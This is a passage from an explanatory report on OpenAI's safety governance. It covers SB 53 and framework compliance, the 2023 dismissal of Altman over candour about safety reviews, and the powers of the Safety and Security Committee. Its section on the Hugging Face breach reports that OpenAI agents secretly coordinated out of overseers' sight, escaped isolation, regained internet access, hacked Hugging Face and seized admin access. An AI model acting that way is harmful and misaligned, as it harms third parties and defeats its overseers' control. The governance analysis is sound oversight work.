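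These precautions were mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the Preparedness Framework also required safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group alleged that OpenAI broke California law by releasing the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

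OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI had found no such ability in its tests, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

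California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the office had announced no finding by early December 2026. OpenAI may have sincerely held its interpretation, but it could have clarified the framework first instead of publishing that interpretation in the safety report released with the model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law lets a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed.

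SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and the company made it in good faith. It doesn't excuse a company for failing to follow its own safety framework, so an honest misreading could still lead to a fine. The directors would be safer than the company, because an honest mistake about the law is not bad faith. They would be in a weaker position if they knew that safety staff disagreed about what a rule meant and let the launch go ahead without resolving the disagreement.

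### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

Three months after that dispute, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the framework SB 53 requires. The new framework has no equivalent of the rule the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking.

OpenAI's framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC, an operating company, responsible for complying with California's law. It makes OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee severe risks "for EU purposes", responsible for the EU code. Important changes to the framework go to those directors and to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee for oversight, though OpenAI does not say that either must approve the changes. The framework gives no role to the board of OpenAI Group, the company whose directors must put the mission first on safety.

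OpenAI Group's directors keep their own duty of oversight even when an operating company is named, and naming one does not show who can stop a launch. The framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of release decisions, which the chief executive or a delegate normally makes. A director in Dublin might therefore be responsible for overseeing a risk that a manager in San Francisco had already accepted. The Irish board would need the test results and a way to object before the European launch.

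Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. Its main objection is that the new document omits the requirement to stop developing a model once it reaches Critical capability. The new document also allows OpenAI to seek outside experts' views without committing it to work with them, and no longer makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. It mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally.

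The new framework is broader in other ways. It covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and it defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI says that it still uses the Preparedness Framework and that the document sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

The criticism is still strong where the two documents differ, because California can fine OpenAI for breaking the framework that SB 53 covers but may be unable to enforce stricter promises made elsewhere. California could argue that the Preparedness Framework is also enforceable because the newer document relies on it for release decisions, but no court has considered this. The binding framework forbids OpenAI to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.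 A regulator could therefore prove more easily that staff skipped a test than that they misjudged its result.

### What a breach means for directors

Once managers ignore a binding framework, the board can no longer answer a Caremark claim by saying that the company broke no law. For directors, that is a bigger consequence than a $1 million fine, which is small compared with the revenue from a major model.

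Only the state attorneys general can seek the laws' main fines. The New York and Illinois laws expressly do not create a private right to sue over violations. Shareholders could probably still bring a derivative suit, because it would rest on the directors' duty to the company under Delaware law, and each statute preserves duties under other laws. They would have to show that the breach harmed the company. A small fine would hardly justify years of litigation, but a breach that also led the company to lose customers or forced it to withdraw the model might.

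Making frameworks binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. A board that wants to keep stricter rules can adopt them as its own policy and require managers to report every exception. Breaking that policy would not violate SB 53, but directors would at least know when managers had made an exception.

The laws also don't cover some serious events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, but the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Most parts of California's definition of a critical safety incident require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and the risk of catastrophe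 materially increases. A board that asked managers to report only what the law covers might never have heard about the break-in from them.

### When the government asks for a delay

The US government has no general power to approve AI models before release. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a voluntary process for developers to give them access to powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. Later that month, before the process existed, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

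The request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science offices. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials were worried because the model's abilities resembled those of Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

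OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported on 26 June in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The company gave the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default", but called it the best route to wider availability within weeks. By 8 July the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI, according to Axios reporting cited in Holmberg (2026), *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The wider release was due the next day.

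OpenAI described its agreement as voluntary. That same month, a binding Commerce Department order on foreign access led Anthropic to take two models offline. Directors must comply with a lawful order or challenge it. With a request, they have to decide whether to agree, and the business judgment rule would normally protect an informed decision either way.

At OpenAI Group, the mission-only clause limits the reasons directors can give for accepting or refusing a delay. They could accept one because the extra time would protect the public, or refuse because defenders urgently needed the model, but they could not accept one simply to protect the company's chances of winning government contracts.

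Directors would also have to decide how the company should use the delay. OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the wider launch of GPT-5.6. For such tests to affect the decision, directors need to know beforehand which results would extend the delay, even if the government were ready to end it.

Choosing who gets early access is a separate decision. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the government's approach an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules. Critics fear that officials could favour some companies. A board could ask for the reason for each refusal and object if that reason had nothing to do with security.

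### When the government raises no objection

GPT-6 Astra went through a government review before its release in September, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said officials had asked for no changes. But the review is voluntary and expressly does not count as permission to launch (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). The European Commission gives no advance permission either, since it has the power to evaluate a model only once the model is on the market.

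If government officials raise no objection, directors can treat that as evidence, but they need to know what the officials tested, how long they had and whether they examined the final version. The law protects directors who rely on experts the company chose with reasonable care, but the company did not choose the government's reviewers. Blue Bell's directors could not defend their lack of oversight by pointing to the company's compliance with food regulators' requirements.

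Officials may also consider a narrower set of risks than the board must. The GPT-5.6 review focused on security, especially cyberattacks, but OpenAI's directors must consider every severe risk, and the company's mission covers people outside the United States.

Clearing a product for launch also does not show that the company is working safely. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, while GPT-5.6 was still in limited release, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an internal cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it was not necessary. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before news that the White House had cleared GPT-5.6. The agents later broke into Hugging Face.

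## What did OpenAI's board know before the releases of 2022 and 2023?

A board that relies on managers for its information may learn too late that they left something out. Former directors of OpenAI say this happened to them repeatedly from late 2022, and that it was a main reason they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, a year later. Altman denies that he lied to them. Much of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, in which lawyers questioned former directors and executives under oath, mostly in depositions (interviews recorded before a trial).

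### A board that could put returns second

Before the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a for-profit company that was not a public benefit corporation. When it announced this company, OpenAI (2019) described the company's "primary fiduciary obligation" as advancing the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles. Investors and employees agreed in writing that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake. According to ProMarket, OpenAI advised investors in their agreements to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

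Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI created the duty by contract, in the company's operating agreement. The directors could hold back a product because the mission required it, without having to balance interests as a PBC's board must or argue that a delay would pay off in the long run.

The first investors' profits were capped at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers said that, under the 2023 terms, Microsoft would take 49% of OpenAI's profits and the nonprofit 2% until outside investors had received $261 billion. The directors did not have to protect that money, but OpenAI needed Microsoft's funding and computers to keep working.

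By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. A majority of the board could add or remove directors, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives*.

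Only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also promised a majority of "independent" directors, but ProMarket points out that this meant only that they held no equity in the company. Altman held none directly, so he could count as independent even though he ran the company. Toner testified that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. OpenAI said that it had put the fund in his name to get started quickly, and that he had no personal financial interest in it. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed at the trial that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a startup incubator he used to run.

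### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the deposition that Robertson, Lopatto and Field covered from the courtroom, Toner said she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern. She presumably meant the outside directors, since the executives on the board would have known about the launch. Musk's side called Zilis as a witness and his lawyers represented her, but McCauley also confirmed that the launch was one of the reasons for dismissing Altman.

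Management had not expected much from ChatGPT. Its underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for more than eight months, and ChatGPT mainly gave the public an easy way to talk to it. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, later described it as a research project to learn how useful OpenAI's models were in conversation. The South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* describes a quiet launch in which OpenAI said little more than that the model "interacts in a conversational way". Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, one of them told The Atlantic.

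On those facts, a manager could reasonably have thought the board did not need to know. That summer the directors had also seen a demonstration of GPT-4, a much stronger model, so they already knew more about what OpenAI could build than ChatGPT's first users would learn.

But a new interface can change the risk even when the model stays the same, because it changes who uses the model and what they use it for. OpenAI was also negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft at the time. Musk's lawyers say Microsoft wanted OpenAI to bring in $100 million in revenue first. A nonprofit board would want to hear about a launch to the general public in those circumstances, and a short email would have been enough.

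The directors' complaint would be stronger if they had told Altman which launches they wanted to hear about. No such instruction came up in the reported testimony. Toner took Altman's silence as a sign that he "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". It could equally mean that nobody had defined the board's role in a launch, which the directors had the authority to do themselves.

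### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft already had a formal body for reviewing new models, the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which was not a board of directors. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, the companies established the DSB's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. The review included tests to discover what a model could do, and GPT-4 was among the models reviewed.

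Microsoft nevertheless put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the DSB had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and was on its AGI readiness team, described the incident to the jury. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think this model was very dangerous but believed the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". On cross-examination she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

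It is harder to establish who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. But the article also says OpenAI's leadership was not told at the time. If Altman knew by the time of the meeting, he withheld information the directors plainly needed. If he did not, the fault lay with Microsoft, or with OpenAI staff who knew and failed to tell him.

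McCauley testified that the board saw the episode as a failure by Altman to disclose information and held it against him. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

Microsoft also changed its account. It first denied using GPT-4 in the Indian tests, and confirmed doing so only after the New Yorker published its investigation. In 2023 its spokesperson had said it began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*.

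It is therefore unclear which model produced the replies that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch. Fortune (2023) reported that one reply read "you are irrelevant and doomed", but could not confirm that the exchange was authentic. If the model was GPT-4, members of the public were finding problems that the DSB was supposed to look for first.

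The Indian test also showed a limit on the directors' power. Musk's lawyers say that since 2021 Microsoft had held the right to commercialise any OpenAI model short of AGI. To stop Microsoft from releasing one, the directors would have needed to hear about the release in time, and they might have needed a contractual right to block it as well as an order to OpenAI's own managers.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

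The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo began with a conversation between Altman and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that when a lawyer asked her whether Altman was telling the truth, as she understood it, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

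Murati's testimony is strong evidence that the accounts differed, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, because Kwon might have given a qualified answer that Altman took for a yes. On the witness stand, Altman would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he attributed the episode to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

The outside directors learned about the conversation secondhand. They asked Sutskever for supporting evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". All the screenshots in the section on the DSB came from Murati. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he never spoke to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had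 wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Whether the review took place is still in dispute. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman released the model without one, and asked David Schizer to assume this. Tokenfeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a brief secondhand summary of the testimony, reports that Murati sent the model through the DSB anyway. If she did, the model was reviewed only because she checked what another executive had told her.

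McCauley confirmed a related complaint that has had less attention. Altman had said that the DSB had approved all three of a set of enhancements to GPT-4, and this also contributed to his dismissal. Toner has also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. If he told the directors about an approval that had not happened, that would be more serious than the Turbo conversation, because he would have misinformed them about the subject they were supposed to oversee.

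### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023), but gave no examples. Brockman quit in protest, and Murati became interim chief executive.

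Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Many had money at stake because OpenAI was arranging a tender offer that would let them sell shares to investors. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, which defends the directors, puts the company's valuation at $80 billion to $90 billion and argues that the letter might have meant more if the staff had not stood to gain from it. But money was probably not their only reason. Murati, whose screenshots filled Sutskever's memo, also wanted Altman back. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

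Microsoft made the threat credible by offering the staff a place at a new company. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers draw up the papers for it, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated in a text exchange with Nadella and Altman that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Nadella called the affair "amateur city" and testified that he could not get a straight answer from the directors about why they had acted.

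The directors could have refused to back down. Sutskever recalled brief talks about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but said Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

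She had a point in principle, since a nonprofit's directors may let a business fail if keeping it alive would defeat the nonprofit's purpose. But most of the staff seemed ready to carry on the same work at Microsoft, which already had broad rights to OpenAI's models and whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would still have had full control of OpenAI, but the company could have done very little.

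Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. His shares were worth about $4 billion, though he said he was not worried about losing them. Altman came back five days after his dismissal. One of his conditions was that the old board leave, and he wanted a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me". Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo stayed.

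Delaying a single launch asks much less of employees and investors than firing a popular chief executive, but they can resist in the same ways if the launch matters enough to them. Directors would have a better chance of keeping the delay in place if, unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, they had already checked the facts with the people involved and could give staff a specific reason, such as a failed test.

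### What WilmerHale found

The new board put Taylor and Summers in charge of an inquiry into the dismissal. In December 2023, they chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, according to OpenAI (2023). The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including some with former directors. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024, but not the report itself.

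WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about "product safety or security", the pace of AI development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or giving him a chance to respond. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

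This seems at first to conflict with McCauley's testimony. She confirmed six reasons for Altman's dismissal, four of which concerned a release or its safety review: ChatGPT, the Indian test, GPT-4 Turbo and the three enhancements. The other two were his stalling on adding an AI safety expert to the board and his alleged misreporting of her views on whether Toner should leave it.

Both accounts can be true. The directors do not seem to have thought that any of these products was too dangerous to release, and Toner rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened them. The directors objected to missing or false information about releases, which WilmerHale could fairly classify as a problem of trust. But a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what the chief executive tells it about safety reviews, so the episodes are still relevant to safety despite WilmerHale's finding.

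WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons for firing Altman, which confirms that the directors believed he had not been candid. The published summary does not say whether they were right, and it does not mention ChatGPT, India or GPT-4 Turbo.

McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and the two had known each other for a long time. She said Taylor had raised those connections himself when D'Angelo interviewed him for a seat. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of either man. Zilis complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Publishing the report without its confidential details would have answered much of this criticism.

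### The argument over self-governance

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. Their experience had taught them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). McCauley drew the same lesson at the trial and argued for stronger government regulation. She said that leaving such decisions to one chief executive when the public good is at stake is "very suboptimal".

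Taylor and Summers rejected their account of events in a reply in the same magazine. They wrote that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that in six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they had found him "highly forthcoming". They regretted that Toner kept returning to questions that the review had examined thoroughly.

Their reply is some evidence about Altman, though a chief executive whom one board has just fired for lack of candour has a strong reason to be open with the next. It is little evidence of whether profit can overwhelm a board. The tender offer and Microsoft's offer to the staff support Toner and McCauley on that question, since the first gave employees a financial reason to oppose the directors and the second protected them if they did.

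But OpenAI's case proves less than they suggest. Investors and staff defeated the directors after they fired the chief executive without explaining why. By WilmerHale's account, the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous product. A board with a clearer case might have kept more support. OpenAI's structure was also weaker than it looked. Half of the six directors were executives, the chief executive could count as independent, and the main partner had rights to the models. A company that avoided those weaknesses might govern itself better.

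OpenAI did fix some of what had gone wrong. In March 2024 it announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, new governance guidelines and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline gives staff another way to report a release that has skipped its review; McCauley had found out about the test in India informally. The board formed a safety committee later that year.

### Which duties were in question?

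The most serious question concerns Altman's own duties as an officer. An officer who knowingly gives directors false information about a safety review is disloyal to the organisation, because directors need accurate information to do their job. Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them, and he disagreed. Their evidence deserves weight, but Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Sutskever had passed on claims that he had not checked. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Both would normally make a witness more favourable to the company.

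ChatGPT's launch is the weakest basis for claiming that Altman broke a duty. He may have misjudged what the board would want to know, but that falls well short of gross negligence. The claims about the DSB are stronger because whether a model went through a review is a question of fact.

The directors had their own duty of oversight. By the end of 2022, the outside directors knew they might not hear about a major launch. They dismissed Altman almost a year later.

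In between, the directors considered adding several AI safety researchers to the board, including Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, but deadlocked. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds. In April 2023, Altman suggested that D'Angelo leave the board because of a conflict of interest. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. A court would be very unlikely to find bad faith in directors who were trying to strengthen the board despite resistance.

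The directors also had simpler remedies. They could have required the DSB to send its decisions directly to the outside directors, or met Kwon and the safety staff without Altman. Either step might have resolved the GPT-4 Turbo dispute quickly. It is unclear from the public testimony whether the directors tried either one.

The dismissal itself raises a duty-of-care question. In his memo, Sutskever named several people the directors might want to interview, and he did not know whether anyone had followed up. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. A plaintiff could compare this with the hasty sale in Smith v. Van Gorkom. But the OpenAI directors had dealt with Altman for years, and they needed only to decide whether they could still rely on him, not to prove that he had lied. A Delaware court would probably have deferred to that decision, as WilmerHale did.

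No court has ruled on any of this, because the jury in Musk v. Altman decided only that Musk had sued too late. The DSB's records could show whether it reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before release, and the board's minutes could show what Altman told the directors about the three enhancements. Even complete records could not show whether better-informed directors would have stopped a release. They might well have approved ChatGPT, which used a model already on the market, and Campbell saw no great danger in the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested in India.

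## What can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stop, and what has it stopped?

In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, OpenAI's new board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Altman was a member, and the committee could only give advice. It can now halt a release, and its chair has testified that it twice formally requested a delay. OpenAI has not said which models the requests concerned, and has said very little about the committee's part in the main safety decisions of 2026.

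### From an advisory group to an independent committee

OpenAI put four directors in charge of the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Altman, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of preparedness, security and alignment science. The committee's first task was to review the company's safety processes within 90 days and make recommendations to the full board.

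Altman and the employees were therefore reviewing their own work. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had dismantled another safety team only weeks earlier. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left that month, and Leike criticised the company when he left.

That summer the board added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, and Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. Altman was still a member of the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment.

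In September 2024 the board made the committee independent, as the committee had recommended. Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Altman, Taylor and the employees left. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), managers would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee would also have authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It had already reviewed the test results for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

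The words "along with" could mean that either the committee or the board can delay a release alone, or that both must agree to a delay. The board set out the committee's powers in a written resolution the day before the announcement. That resolution probably shows which meaning is correct, but OpenAI has not published it.

OpenAI also planned to combine its safety rules into one framework, which the committee would approve. But under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leadership decides on changes. It is unclear whether the committee must also approve them.

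### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Until October 2025, the board could have revoked these powers at any time. The restructuring agreements turned them into promises to California and Delaware. In an interview a few days later, Kolter said the agreements mostly confirmed the authority the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

The committee's role is to oversee how OpenAI and the companies it controls handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models. These are the main terms of the agreement between the California Attorney General and OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation:

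| Term | What OpenAI promised | What is not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval right | A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | The contract |
| Power to halt | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds | The 2024 resolution that defines its authority |
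| Chair | The chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can attend all meetings of the company's board | Which meetings the chair attends |
| Separate directors | Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | The services agreement |
| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | |

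The committee can halt a release even if the model passes every test in the Preparedness Framework. It can do so if it thinks managers set a threshold too high or worries about a danger the framework doesn't cover.

An approval right is stronger than a power to halt releases, because managers have to come to the committee before a release, rather than leaving the committee to find out about a risky one in time to stop it. OpenAI promised both, but the agreement describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice," meaning the practice before the restructuring, and OpenAI has not explained what that practice was.

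The Preparedness Framework does not require the board's approval for a normal release. However, Kolter has testified about a "final review" of models. TechCrunch also reported that the committee has the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, according to a Ukrainian version of the article (Syzov, 2026). Perhaps the committee reviews the most important models before launch and leaves the rest to managers.

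Kolter's right to observe the company's board entitles him to the information its directors regularly get, and to anything else they get about safety. It does not cover information that managers withhold from those directors, and withholding information from directors was the complaint against Altman in 2022 and 2023.

On paper, the company must provide the employees, research and models that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides if the two sides disagree. The term does not name the committee, but the Foundation could use it to get Kolter a team of testers.

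The Foundation must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but it does not need the state's consent. It could not simply abolish the committee's power to halt releases, because OpenAI promised that the committee would keep that power. It might still be able to make smaller changes, such as giving the committee less time for a review.

### How the committee can bind a separate company

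A board committee has only the powers its board gives it. OpenAI Group is a separate company with its own directors, so it does not automatically have to obey a committee of the Foundation's board. Suppose the committee votes on Tuesday to hold back a model due to launch on Thursday, and the chief executive wants to launch it anyway.

The main obstacle to launching against the committee's vote would be the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The company would be breaking that contract, and the Foundation could ask a court to stop the launch.

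Delaware only recently made such contracts legally secure. In February 2024 a Delaware judge struck down an agreement that required the investment bank Moelis to get its founder's approval for many board decisions, because the agreement took too much power from the board. A few months later the legislature amended the state's corporation law to let a company give its shareholders approval rights by contract (section 122(18)). The Foundation is a shareholder, so its contract is probably valid, but no court has considered it.

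The Foundation could also dismiss the company's directors. The mission-only clause gives them little reason to defy the committee for the sake of investors.

Both remedies depend on the Foundation's board, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. California could sue to enforce its agreement, and it is entitled to a copy of the contract. A judge can issue a temporary order within two days, but only if someone asks. A chief executive who launched over a formal objection would also have to explain the launch to the company's safety staff, some of whom would probably tell the press.

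Outsiders can't judge how well this would work without seeing the contract and the 2024 resolution. They do not know how many members must agree to block a release, how much notice managers have to give, or whether the approval right covers models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. According to the trial transcript reported in Not For Private Gain (2026), he testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He also said that its requests for information or data before the final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

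OpenAI wanted the court to believe that its nonprofit was still in charge, so Kolter had a reason to present the committee as active. But he was under oath and OpenAI's records could have contradicted him, so his testimony is good evidence that the delays happened. It is much weaker evidence of how tough the committee is. It is unclear from his reported testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and whether the requests came before or after the restructuring.

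The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays did them little harm. A three-day wait for a missing test result would be much easier to accept than a delay that let a competitor launch first. "Requested" is also a mild word for a committee that can order a halt, although that power would make it hard for managers to refuse its requests.

The informal delays may be better evidence of how the committee normally works. Members can hold up a launch, without accusing anyone, by refusing to finish a review until they have seen more data. Insisting on that data is also roughly what the duty of care requires of them.

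The limited release of GPT-5.6 was not one of these delays. The government asked for it in June, a month after Kolter testified.

### The Hugging Face breach

On the day Kolter was in court, AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work in isolation from one another began exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's reports, describes how they improvised a message board inside the company's systems. Staff noticed it in May but did not understand what it meant.

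Staff let a cybersecurity test continue after linking it to suspicious activity on 27 June. A week later, the agents crashed a server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate and regained access to the internet.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face that involved over 17,000 actions. They ran code on the company's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

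OpenAI's monitors for reading the agents' reasoning did not run on these tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI has not named the people who decided to continue the tests in June or resume them in July. It is also not public whether anyone told the committee about the warnings before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation in August, and California's attorney general is conducting another, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the restructuring agreements.

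The committee's role includes model development, so it could probably have required OpenAI to stop the tests if it had known about them. The tests harmed Hugging Face without any release, and a committee that sees a model only at the final review before launch cannot prevent such accidents.

What the committee knew also matters legally. If managers told it nothing, the directors' reporting system missed one of the company's most serious risks, as Blue Bell's did with listeria. If the committee heard in June and let the tests continue, a court would ask whether the warning was clear enough to count as a red flag. OpenAI has not said whether its committee has a procedure like Boeing's for quickly learning of serious incidents.

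Not For Private Gain argues that the breach was foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to see in hindsight, since security teams investigate a lot of strange activity that turns out to be harmless. But by 7 July, OpenAI's staff had linked the activity to the tests and watched the agents crash a server. They had enough evidence to keep the tests off until someone senior had looked into it.

### Who slowed GPT-6 Astra?

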